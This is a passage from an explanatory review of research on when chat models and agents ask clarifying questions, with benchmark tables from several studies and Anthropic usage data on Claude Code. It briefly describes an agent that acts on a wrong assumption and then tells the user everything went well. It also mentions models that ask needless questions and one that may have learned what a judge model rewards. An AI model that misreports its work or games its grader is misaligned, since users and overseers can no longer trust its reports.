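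Badly chosen questions waste time. *CollabLLM* (2025) reports a study in which 201 people each used an ordinary model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or a model trained to collaborate over several turns. People using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one, which means the prompted model took about 6% longer than the ordinary one. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one user complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

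There is less evidence on whether questions drive people away. In the 2020 product search experiment, users were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. People with a set target in an experiment are probably more patient than people who want a quick answer from a chatbot.

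*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found in search engine logs that dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a clarification panel than in sessions overall. But people chose whether to use the panel, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Neither study measures how many chatbot users leave when they get a question instead of an answer.

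### A side effect of asking

Questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered two clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the response, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. These times exclude the time spent answering the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking saved time overall. Only 17% agreed that the questions took extra effort.

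People who had answered clarifying questions accepted 76% of correct responses without changes, compared with 61% for people who had not. They also accepted 52% of responses that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses they received followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group received responses that followed randomly chosen preferences.

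Whether people accepted a flawed response also depended on where the mistake was. In one task, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. A flawed response followed the user's answer but recommended a lock whose mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Across all the tasks, people accepted 60% of flawed responses when the mistake was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

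A question can therefore reduce the chance of a misunderstanding while making other mistakes more harmful, because the user is less likely to catch them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants apply extra checks to the parts of a response they have asked the user about. In the smart lock example, the assistant would check the delivery date against the one-week deadline before recommending self-installation.

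## Do agents that carry out long tasks ask at the right moments?

Suppose the user with the two reports wants an agent to read "the report", create a task for each recommendation, assign the tasks to departments and email the people in charge. If the agent picks the auditor's report when the user meant the consultant's, it will create six wrong tasks and send several wrong emails, and it may then tell the user that everything went well. In tests, agents often make mistakes like this. They do much better when they ask questions, but some rarely ask, and those that ask a lot often ask about the wrong things.

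### What changes when the model acts

An agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones, so a wrong assumption spreads. *DiscoBench*, the test of search agents in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, has a question about a game by the Chinese developer Pathea that "won an award". From there the agent must find a publisher, another game by that publisher, and finally a date. Two of Pathea's games fit the description, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong one still finds a real publisher, and nothing in its later searches points back to the mistake. (A careful agent could avoid this one, because the question also says the game is a sequel, and *Portia* came first.)

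In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's API as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If these actions were spread randomly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the true share of tasks that long is likely to be below 55%.

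The user may also be away, so a question that takes a minute to answer in a chat can hold up an agent for an hour. The longer delay weighs against asking in the calculation from the previous section and gives an agent more reason to find answers itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. With the two reports, the agent could look up who runs each department, but it would have to ask which report the user had in mind.

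### How much a missing detail matters

*LHAW* measures what happens when such details are missing. Researchers at Scale AI took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real bugs in code. Gemini 3 Flash identified pieces of information in each task, estimated how much damage losing each one would do and how easily an agent could guess it, then deleted one or two. The deleted information could concern what to produce, which rules to follow, where to find the data, or background knowledge.

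One payroll task no longer included the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. It still required a file with a "Total Earnings" column, so a sensible agent could probably work out what to do. To find out which deletions mattered, the researchers ran agents several times on each shortened task. They called a detail critical if every attempt failed without it, and benign if every attempt succeeded. They also removed tasks that the deletion had turned into different but complete ones, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". This left 285 tasks.

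The table gives the average share of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Complete task | Details missing | Details missing, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking restored more than half of the lost success on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany.

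The size of the drop is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks were chosen because agents always failed them without the missing detail. The researchers also kept only tasks that three of the models had already solved with no details missing. This sets those models' starting score at 100%, though they might score lower if they tried the complete tasks again.

The evidence that asking helps is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same shortened tasks with and without a simulated user. On the 50 MCP-Atlas tasks with critical gaps, average success rose from about 10% without the user to just over 60% with one. Where the missing detail was benign, there was almost nothing to gain from asking. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse when it could ask (85% instead of 95%), but that is a difference of two tasks out of 20 and may be chance.

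Vague wording can do more harm than a plain omission. For example, one spreadsheet task gave the exact colour code for its header cells, which the researchers could either delete or replace with "a specific shade of blue". When they tried both methods on the TheAgentCompany tasks, deletion produced 146 critical gaps and vague wording produced 173, out of roughly 230 each. They suggest that an agent can notice missing information, whereas a vague phrase leads it to a confident wrong assumption.

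Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, found a similar pattern in short programming problems. They made each of 750 problems unclear in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a loose one. In a separate check, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 89% of the clarified problems but only 9% of the unclear ones. It solved about 7% of the problems with loose terms and about 10% of each of the other two kinds.

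### Asking, guessing and searching again

Models differ widely in how often they ask. The next table shows the share of runs in which each model in *LHAW* asked the simulated user at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
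| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These rates are much higher than those of chat models, but the agents had help from their prompt, which said that the task might be missing critical information, that they should ask the user for it, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few real users write anything like this.

Even with that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on office work but in only 11% on code. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because an agent can learn a lot by reading and running code. The software that ran the agents also differed between the benchmarks. But GPT-5.2 kept asking on SWE-Bench Pro, and its success rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models hardly asked, and their results changed by at most four percentage points. They probably missed questions that would have helped.

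Agents ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. With fewer questions, it completed 56% of the graded steps instead of 65%. It averaged about one question per run when critical information was missing and the user was waiting, and about one in every five runs when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

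DiscoBench shows how often agents ask clarifying questions without a reminder. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, and each requires a chain of searches with one to three ambiguous points. A simulated user has a clue that resolves each ambiguity. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, gave agents either a neutral prompt or one that warned of possible ambiguity and encouraged clarifying questions.

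| Model | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, with reminder | Questions per task, neutral prompt | Questions per task, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

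The tasks have 2.2 ambiguous points on average, so the models asked about well under half of them without a reminder. Some models went wrong before reaching every point. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of the questions correctly, about twice its score with the neutral prompt.

The reminder raised Gemini's accuracy by 12 points but did not change Claude's. With the reminder, Claude asked nearly twice as many questions and completed more of the intermediate steps, but one unresolved ambiguity is enough to make the final answer wrong.

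A model's willingness to ask is also separate from its ability to ask good questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question per 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions addressed the ambiguity in the task. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions were both on target and followed by progress.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* examines what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. The agents almost never asked before searching, and OpenAI also wants its models to search first. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed after three searches or fewer and 52% for those that guessed after more than three. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed on more than two thirds of the points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 40%.

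The study treats repeated searching as a major failure because an agent that keeps searching has probably seen several candidates and should realise that it can't choose between them. That is plausible, but the five-point gap between the two kinds of guessing is weak evidence that extra searches do harm, because harder cases take more searches and MiniMax-M2.7 did slightly better when it searched more. The advantage of asking is far too large to be explained by differences in difficulty, although real users won't always have a decisive clue to give.

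Agents detected false statements more easily than descriptions that fit two things. One question refers to the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname for a country. A search finds no match, so the agent has a sign that something is wrong. Another question asks about a city that ranks among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich on a world list or Harbin on a Chinese one. Here the agent quickly finds a plausible city and moves on, so it can miss that it needs to ask which list the user means.

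Raising Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous points it correctly asked about from 37% to 47%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

### What is wrong with the questions

A judge model checked the questions in *LHAW* for faults. The table shows how often it found each fault, counting only runs in which the agent asked something.

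| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little | Asked about the wrong things | Worded questions poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 47% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 46% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 39% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 36% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 35% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 stands out for asking too many questions. On MCP-Atlas, it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, its frequent questions gave it the best result of any model.

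By this count, the Gemini models under-asked most often, but only slightly more often than the Claude models. The count excludes runs in which an agent asked nothing, which is the most extreme form of under-asking. The low share of runs in which the Gemini models asked anything is therefore stronger evidence that they under-ask than the judge's verdicts are.

The judge looked for badly timed questions, such as those that came after the agent had needed the answer, or long lists of questions asked before the agent had explored anything. It found such faults in at most 4% of runs. When agents do ask, they are more likely to ask about something unimportant, or to leave out the detail that mattered, than to ask at the wrong time.

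The average rate of under-asking was 48% in runs that failed despite a question and 26% in all runs with questions. Incomplete questions may have caused some of these failures, but tasks with more missing details are also harder. Sometimes the agent got the right answer but didn't use it properly. The judge found this in 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, though it had only 32.

Li and colleagues sort the failures of coding agents into three classes:

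- The agent makes a silent guess and writes the code.
- It asks a question too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?"
- It invents a constraint, such as "I will assume the data is sorted."

They report that silent guesses are most common when the agent has only one turn, but give no counts. Their example of an invented constraint is a stated assumption, which is a milder fault than a silent guess.

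Another of their examples shows how hard it is to say when a question is necessary. The clear version of the task is to sort a list by the "id" key, and the unclear version uses "organize" instead of "sort". GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and if so in which order. CodeLlama, an older open model, sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which counted as a failure. But the clear version doesn't give an order either, and ascending is the usual default in programming, so CodeLlama's guess was probably right.

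There is also some disagreement about whether an agent should ask several things at once. Li and colleagues praise GPT-5-Coder for putting related questions in one message. It recovered 95% of the missing requirements, on average within the first or second turn. Qwen2.5-Coder, which asked about one thing and identified the next only after waiting for a reply, recovered 64%. The judge in *LHAW* counted bundled questions as a fault, which is the main reason for GPT-5.2's 97% in the last column of the table above.

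When the user is away from the screen, putting several questions in one message is usually better, because sending three separately could interrupt the user and stop the agent three times in an afternoon. The user may answer only some of the questions, but a short numbered list would reduce that risk. Anthropic's rule of one question per response in the Claude apps makes more sense in a chat, where the user is there to reply.

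The exact scores in *ClarEval* call for some caution. The prompt told the agents to ask questions and not to guess, and the paper prints identical breakdowns for two different measures, so at least one breakdown must be wrong. Still, GPT-5 recovered 75% of the missing requirements when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and 40% in Aider, another coding tool, which suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

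### Fewer questions that the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking about a software fault. They had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information. On 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the error message, seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, but the estimates overlap too much for the order to be certain.

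A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Someone who reports a bug can share an error message or run a command and copy the output, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. This is an approximation, since a real user could look up a version number that wasn't in the original report.

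They used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters that only writes clarifying questions. Training rewarded questions that were specific to the report but not already answered in it, that the user could answer, and that concerned the most valuable kinds of information. A separate agent received the answers and wrote the fix. The table gives results for 250 reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

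| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions worked as well as GPT-5's, leading to 92 fixes against 89, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It restored three quarters of the success that the agent lost when information was missing.

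CLARITI asked about errors more often than GPT-5 did, in 26% of its questions compared with 10%. When a report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few users would understand.

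Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, the same as for GPT-5. A typical CLARITI user would get three questions and be able to answer one, while a GPT-5 user would get about five and be able to answer about two.

More questions didn't always help. As the number per report rose, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. This could be partly because vague reports prompt more questions and are also harder to fix. The training experiments are more convincing. A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per report, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. With a version trained without the reward for valuable information, the agent fixed 32.0%. For one report, the full version of CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions.

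This experiment can't show whether an agent would ask at the right moment, because all the questions came before the work began. An agent that had already read the code might discover a gap that wasn't apparent from the report, or find that it no longer needed to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 is better at noticing gaps that are visible only to someone who understands the code.

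### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Usage data can show what agents do with real users, who don't have a prepared list of missing details. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. As tasks became more complex, Claude's requests for clarification and users' interruptions both became more frequent, but the requests increased faster.

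Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the study's summary, on the most complex tasks Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

Claude also classified the reasons for which it had stopped. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
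|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for clarification in the narrow sense of resolving an unclear request. Asking the user to choose between approaches can also be a clarifying question if the user has a preference that would change the result. Asking for a missing password is different, because the request may be clear and the agent can't continue without the password.

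Claude asks more often on more complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it makes changes, may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at random points would probably ask more often on them. The study doesn't measure what happened when Claude asked or what would have happened if it hadn't, and both are needed to judge the timing.

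Users' reasons for interrupting Claude hint at questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases Claude had presumably made an assumption when it could have asked, while in others it had made a mistake that no question would have prevented. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

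An interruption can catch a wrong assumption only if the user is watching. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so evidently many were still paying attention. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so the data contain few tasks that ran for hours while the user did something else.

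Claude Code has also changed since then. On several plans, it no longer relies on the user to review each command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's reason is that users approved 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Claude used those prompts to get permission to run a command, not to clarify what the user meant, so removing them doesn't remove any clarifying questions. But each prompt also gave the user a chance to see that Claude had opened the wrong file.

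## Why do models guess, and can they be trained to ask?

Chat models can often tell that a question might be ambiguous, but they usually answer it anyway. The leading explanation is that the people who rate responses during training choose between single responses, and a complete answer looks better to them than a clarifying question, whose benefit comes a turn later.

Suppose a rater compares two responses to "Who won the US Open?" One names Novak Djokovic and describes the final. The other asks whether the user means the men's or women's singles. The question would lead to the right answer for more people, but the rater has to choose before seeing a reply. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to score answers above questions.

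Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this explanation, as speculation, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. An example in *CollabLLM* is consistent with it. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One response immediately gave code that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another response asked about such choices first. A judge model gave the code a higher score for helpfulness, although the code was wrong. But this is one example with a judge model in place of human raters, and neither study examined the preference data behind a commercial model.

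### Labels that look one turn ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed how training compares an answer with a question:

1. They take a question with several correct answers and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. The model proposes a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then answers.
4. Each response gets a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.

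If two users ask who won the US Open, one meaning the men's event and the other the women's, answering "Novak Djokovic" satisfies only the first. Asking which event they mean satisfies both, so the question is labeled as the better response. If the model doesn't know who won the women's event, asking also satisfies only one user, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. The labels therefore discourage questions whose answers the model can't use.

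The researchers trained three base models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The questions came from AmbigQA and the larger collection it draws on. Before DPO, the models learned from clarifying questions written by GPT-4. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions for how well the final answers matched what the simulated users wanted.

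| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, future-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Future-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by four to six points, but both methods ranked clarifying questions only against other clarifying questions. The result shows that single-turn scores are poor at identifying a useful question, but not that they favour answers over questions.

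Asking a clarifying question also helped when the user's question was already clear. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, a slightly larger gain than on ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. The gain may instead have come from hints, since the simulated users knew the answer and a real person asking the question wouldn't. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer.

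The models that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on about 56% to 61% of the questions. Llama 2's choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). Looking ahead therefore helped these models learn what to ask more than it helped them learn when to ask.

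### Other explanations for guessing

Models may also guess because their training data contains few clarifying questions. If so, adding examples should help, and sometimes it does. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who built VagueBench, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on good clarifying conversations. The model then asked questions about 85.6% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but only 6.4% of complete requests, up from 1.6%.

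But examples aren't always enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,300 clarifying conversations, and the resulting model never asked a question in their main test. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't establish how much of the guessing is due to a shortage of examples.

Benchmarks may contribute to guessing too. They usually give no credit for a clarifying question, so a developer who selects models by their scores has little reason to keep one that asks. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) point out in *When and What to Ask* that most training methods are also designed for single-turn answers.

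One of Li, Wu and Meng's experiments shows that delaying the reward isn't a complete solution. Their model could ask a simulated user for clarification before answering, and its reward depended only on the final answer, but it still asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries, so a model that almost never asks has few chances to learn that asking leads to a higher reward. Even if preference labels created the habit of guessing, a better reward might not remove it.

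### CollabLLM: rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM scores a response by what happens after it. Given a conversation so far, the model writes a response. The model and a simulated user with a particular goal then continue the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average score of several such continuations. The score for a conversation is:

task success − length penalty + engagement

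Task success might be how closely the finished document matches a target article, or whether code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A clarifying question earns nothing for task success by itself, but it can score highly if the user's reply leads to a better result.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on document writing, programming and mathematics, with GPT-4o mini as the user. They compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

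| Model | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| With a prompt to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

*CollabLLM* describes this as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best baseline. In absolute terms, the gains over the prompted model were two percentage points in programming and four in mathematics. The trained model also used fewer words per conversation. Its engagement score for documents rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but training had rewarded engagement directly.

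To test whether looking ahead mattered, the researchers trained other versions on the immediate response alone. These versions did worse on the document task, even when their reward included efficiency and engagement.

### AskBench: checkpoints for missing information

AskBench, a benchmark by Zhao, Fang and Cheng, turns exam questions into conversations. A language model removes or blurs details that determine the answer and lists them as checkpoints. One question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis from his heart trace. The degraded version reduces the description to "a patient presents with chest pain". The checkpoints are his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the trace.

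A judge model then decides whether each response is a question or an answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. If it is an answer, the judge compares it with the correct one. The model has three turns and must answer by the last.

The questions in a separate set contain false claims instead of leaving out information. In one, the user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and the model has to correct this claim before answering.

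The same checkpoints provide the reward for training:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about every checkpoint | +1.0 |
| Asks about some checkpoints | +0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5 7B on degraded mathematics and medical questions. The next table shows results on 400 test questions with missing details. Coverage is the share of final answers that came after the model had resolved every checkpoint.

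| Model | Correct answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2% | 21.4% |
| FATA, a prompt to ask before answering | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| AskToAct 7B, trained to clarify when using tools | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on checkpoints | 61.5% | 67.9% |

The rise in coverage is good evidence that the trained model asked about more of the missing details. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret, because training also raised the model's score from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical exam questions, which required no clarification. A version trained on false claims scored 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Such scores from a seven-billion-parameter model suggest that some test questions resembled the training data, or that the model had learned which answers the judge model scored highly, since the same judge provided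 both the training rewards and the test scores. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test of missing details with another judge, the trained model still beat the original by a wide margin.

The version trained for questions with false claims corrected every false claim before answering in 89.4% of cases, up from 18.8%. But it answered only 54.8% correctly, compared with 84.0% for Gemini. In 46.3% of cases, it also asked an unnecessary question after dealing with all the claims.

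### CIGAsk: rewarding useful replies

AskBench's reward requires a list of checkpoints for every question. CIGAsk, the method Li, Wu and Meng introduced in September 2026, requires only the correct answer and a label marking whether the question is ambiguous. It adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

One reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

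information reward = 0.3 × [ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)]

CIGAsk limits the difference in logarithms to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3, so a single question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15.

The other reward is a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
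| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets no bonus for answering a clear question without asking for clarification, so it can earn a positive bonus only by asking about an ambiguous one.

Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can set against future tax), and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019. Without a reply, the frozen model gives the 2019 figure a probability of 40%. The model asks, "Which year?" and the user says 2019, which raises the probability to 90%. The information reward is 0.3 × ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24. With invented probabilities for some other cases, the rewards are:

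| What happens | Probability without → with reply | Information reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year | 40% → 90% | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| Asks for "more context" and learns nothing | 40% → 40% | 0 | +0.30 |
| Gets a misleading reply | 40% → 20% | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Answers without asking | No reply | 0 | −0.30 |
| Asks although the question names the year | 80% → 90% | +0.04 | −0.30 |

The bonus alone would reward "Can you give more context?" as much as "Which year?", but the information reward distinguishes them. During training, CIGAsk assigns the information reward to the question that earned it and applies the bonus and the final-answer reward to the whole conversation.

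Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The main dataset, PACIFIC, has questions about financial tables and text, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The next table gives results for the larger model on 1,952 test questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

| Method | F1 | Asks: ambiguous | Asks: clear |
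|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first (FATA) | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose (ReAct) | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information reward without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
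| CIGAsk with both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Without it, the model's questions also failed about twice as often, for example because it answered its own question. The information reward improved the answers that followed a question. SGP, an earlier training method built on Gemma 2 9B, had a reported F1 of 0.726.

Much of CIGAsk's advantage over prompting comes from ordinary training on the task, since fine-tuning alone raised F1 to 0.581 even though the fine-tuned model never asked a question. The further rise to 0.795 is better evidence for the reinforcement learning. CIGAsk also beat fine-tuning on two other datasets after separate training on each. It scored 0.724 against 0.638 on AbgCoQA, which has questions about short passages, and got 51.1% exact matches against 10.9% on an open-ended factual set. Each result comes from a single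 training run.

Freezing the copy that estimates the probabilities was important. When the model under training scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. F1 also fell, to 0.677, when a three-billion-parameter model simulated the user. That model's reply was consistent with what the user meant in only one of eight manually checked cases.

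### Training compared with prompting

Li and colleagues found that prompting wasn't enough to make the model selective about when to ask for clarification. With FATA it asked every time, and with ReAct it asked more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous.

Prompting also failed to make the newer Qwen3.5 27B selective about when to ask questions on VagueBench. Zhang, Bao and colleagues instead trained it with DialogGRPO, which rewards each question for the missing details it recovers and the likely quality of the resulting answer. The trained model asked about 91.2% of the vaguest requests and 5.2% of the complete ones.

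That selectivity didn't transfer well. On AmbigQA, the model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. Judging by its scores, about two thirds of the questions it asked about were ambiguous, compared with the nearly 60% expected if it had chosen at random. The model may have learned to recognise the way VagueBench removes details more than ambiguity in general.

Prompting still costs much less than retraining, and a developer who uses a commercial model through an API often can't retrain it. The comparisons also involve small or medium-sized open models. A stronger model might be more selective about when to ask if given an instruction such as "ask only if the answer would change the result".

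### Over-asking and under-asking after training

All four training methods below made models ask more often about unclear requests, and all of them also increased the number of needless questions.

| Method and test | Asks when unclear: before → after | Asks when clear: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM on AbgCoQA | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| Training on AskBench checkpoints, tested on IN3 | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
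| CIGAsk on PACIFIC | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |
| DialogGRPO on VagueBench | 2% → 91% | 2% → 5% |

Because most PACIFIC questions are clear, asking about 26% of the clear ones would make most of CIGAsk's clarifying questions needless. In 100 typical questions, it would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The base model makes a large difference. With Gemma 2 9B, CIGAsk asked about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would mean 13 useful clarifying questions and about three needless ones per 100. On two sets of trivia and search questions that it hadn't trained on, the Qwen version asked less than 10% of the time.

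The reward probably explains why the model asks needless questions after training on AskBench's checkpoints. Every training question had a missing detail or a false claim, so the model never practised answering a clear question immediately. The exact rate of needless questions on IN3, a set of tasks for agents, means little because the test seems to have included only eight clear tasks. Every published figure for those tasks is a multiple of one eighth.

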